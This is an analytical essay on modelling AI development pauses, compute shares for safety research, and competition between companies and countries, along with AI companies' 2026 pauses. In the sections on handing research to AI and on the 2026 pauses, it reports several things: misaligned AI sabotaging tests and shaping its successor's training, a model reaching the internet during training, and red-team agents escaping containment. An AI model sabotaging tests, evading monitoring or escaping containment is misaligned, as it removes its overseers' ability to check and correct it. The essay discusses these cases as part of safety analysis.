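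### How much of this follows from the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs, and Gan calls his numbers a scenario rather than estimates. The 15 per cent risk after a pause depends heavily on the 40 per cent he borrowed, because that figure determines how productive safety research is in his formulas. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 per cent, the formulas would give a risk of about 38 per cent after the same pause. If it were a tenth as productive, they would give about 68 per cent.

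He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people equally well from later ones, a point on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. If only half of that knowledge carries over to the final model, an immediate pause reduces the risk to 31 per cent instead of 15. He further assumes that the danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, because such an AI, if people still control it, could help align its successors.

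The plan relies on growing help from AI, but the baseline does not build this in. At a fixed share of computing power, safety knowledge grows at the same rate every month, even though the company ends with eight times as many chips and much better AI. The constant rate could still include some help from AI if each halving of the danger takes more work than the last. When Gan let the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff, an immediate pause was still best. A later pause was better only if half of the early knowledge also faded. In that case, the best time to start was after nine months, which left a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30.

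The table of work done seems to support late pauses, since each month yields the most research then. In Gan's model, early pauses are better because AI is less dangerous then. Which is better depends on whether AI's usefulness for alignment grows faster than the danger of keeping it running. Regardless of his particular numbers, extra time in the model reduces the danger of running AI only through what people learn during that time.

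### The share of computing power for safety

Giving safety research more chips increases the work done in a window without lengthening it. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. Half of what a company normally learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(share / 5%)

Raising the share of chips used for safety from 5 to 20 per cent makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and using all of them makes it only 2.7 times as fast. If AI researchers could turn chips into alignment research as easily as Leike hopes, the gain could be much larger.

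Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up chips for safety research. Taking them from customers doesn't change when AI capabilities arrive, while taking them from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. When customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the takeoff, and safety gets most of the extra computing power early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, it falls to 14 per cent.

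In this model, it is better to take chips for alignment work from customers than from capabilities research if customers can use the research chips once the takeoff is over, because they then gain a lot from its finishing early. But if capabilities research uses more than about 64 per cent of computing power, it is better to take the chips from there. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading company, which spent at least 73 per cent of its computing budget on something other than paying customers. On those figures, the chips should come from capabilities research.

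Others have proposed much larger shares for safety than Gan's 5 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has suggested minimum shares of 25 per cent for published safety research and 70 per cent for customers, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Inspectors could count chips quite easily but would find it harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. Good safety research can also make AI more capable.

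### Competition between companies and countries

A company that slows down may fall behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to use for capabilities research. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three. A company that speeds up therefore gets the full benefit of its head start but takes account of only part of the danger to the industry.

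| Arrangement | Share for capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen in the companies' joint interest | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered H by 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction about 33 times as large. If only one company adopts the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller than when the rule binds everyone. Each company would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement to follow the rule.

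Gan assumed that racing companies would choose a 50 per cent share and set the value of a head start to produce that choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the 18-month pace, but not whether it is that strong. It also leaves out customers' influence on the companies' decisions and holds safety research at 5 per cent. When Gan raised the safety share to 25 per cent for every company, they used all their remaining chips for capabilities research, and the risk fell only to 54 per cent.

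The one-year limit on delay reflects the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a country six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. The rival needs more than six months because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and this help runs out as the gap closes.

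An agreement between the two countries could allow a longer pause, but it would become harder to keep over time. Both countries would keep adding chips during the pause, so the later one of them secretly broke the agreement, the faster it could advance. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months before monitoring costs more than it is worth. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement with China includes a five-year pause, which would need far better conditions than these.

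Better security against model theft lets a company pause for longer, because rivals that can't steal its models take longer to catch up. It also raises D. If alignment research doubles its speed every four months, two more months at the end of a one-year window would add about 19 months of work, or about seven if a fifth of the work can't speed up.

### Handing research decisions to AI

The fifth of the work that AI doesn't speed up could be mostly people choosing what to study and checking the results. If AI did that part too, a two-year window would allow 30 years' worth of work instead of 6.3. This is a strong reason to hand alignment research over completely, provided people can trust the AI.

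Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research divide this handover into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Companies have handed over decisions the least, and people still approve important steps, such as expensive training runs and model releases. But in one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people chose only the direction.

Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. An AI with power over decisions could also approve safety experiments that waste time, or favour designs that make future models harder to monitor. People might not notice, since a poor choice of research question is harder to recognise than faulty code. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones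 that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

A company could let AI make decisions about alignment but keep people in charge of capabilities research, since delays there lengthen the window. But companies have more reason to do the opposite, because capabilities research is easier to check and whoever automates it first may gain a lasting lead. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports a growing argument about whether companies intend to let AI take over altogether. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning this, while he thinks it has no plan.

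### What the companies did in 2026

The argument's fourth premise is that people will use the window for alignment work. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise to do so, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

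The companies did pause parts of their work later in the year, mostly after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training and moved resources to safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down, although the companies had no formal agreement.

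| Reported in | Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
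| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that this could allow a year or two for alignment, testing, and learning how models work inside. Eight days later, an OpenAI model got onto the internet during training, and the company stopped training its most capable models.

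OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. This work was valuable, but most of it was about containing AI rather than aligning it.

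Meanwhile, AI kept improving. ETV Bharat noted that METR was still studying Anthropic's acceleration when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic released new models in September and November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and over 100 more employees were following. Smaller-scale capabilities research continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't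 satisfied with its security by January.

Six weeks is short compared with the pauses in Gan's papers. If every company stopped all capabilities research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff and moved the chips to safety research, by his formulas the risk would be about 66 per cent instead of 75. If only one of three equally dangerous companies did so and the others carried on, the risk would be about 72 per cent. Anthropic's delay is a smaller step because it affects only part of the company's capabilities research.

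Anthropic also adopted a rule that more directly affects whether alignment or capabilities research speeds up first. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, but it can use it for alignment and security. This is a shorter version of the head start that Wehner suggested. If the new model doubled the speed of alignment research, safety researchers could do in those two weeks what would normally take four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, in which researchers working at that speed could do four to six months' worth of work with each new model.

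### Whether competing companies will stop

Sceptics argue that companies will not stop for long enough to matter, because each fears that a rival will use the time to get ahead. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early lead could become permanent once AI builds its own successors. Anthropic's policy change in February fits this argument, because it made the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead.

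But Anthropic did later delay a training run without waiting for anyone else. Amodei says six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also believes one company's good practices spread to others. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this idea but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He also points out that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic pushes others to go faster.

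Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Outsiders never saw the original date and can't check when training starts, and the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei says probably erased much of a lead of several months. But this delayed the release of a finished model, so it didn't necessarily slow the research behind the next one.

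Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough and wants Congress to bind every American company. His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Gan's model would predict this, since a rule that binds everyone removes much of the reason to race. But companies that support a rule in principle may still fight over its details, and an American law would not bind China.

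How long a slowdown has to last depends on how much alignment work remains. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations fail, he wants to resume slowly. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.
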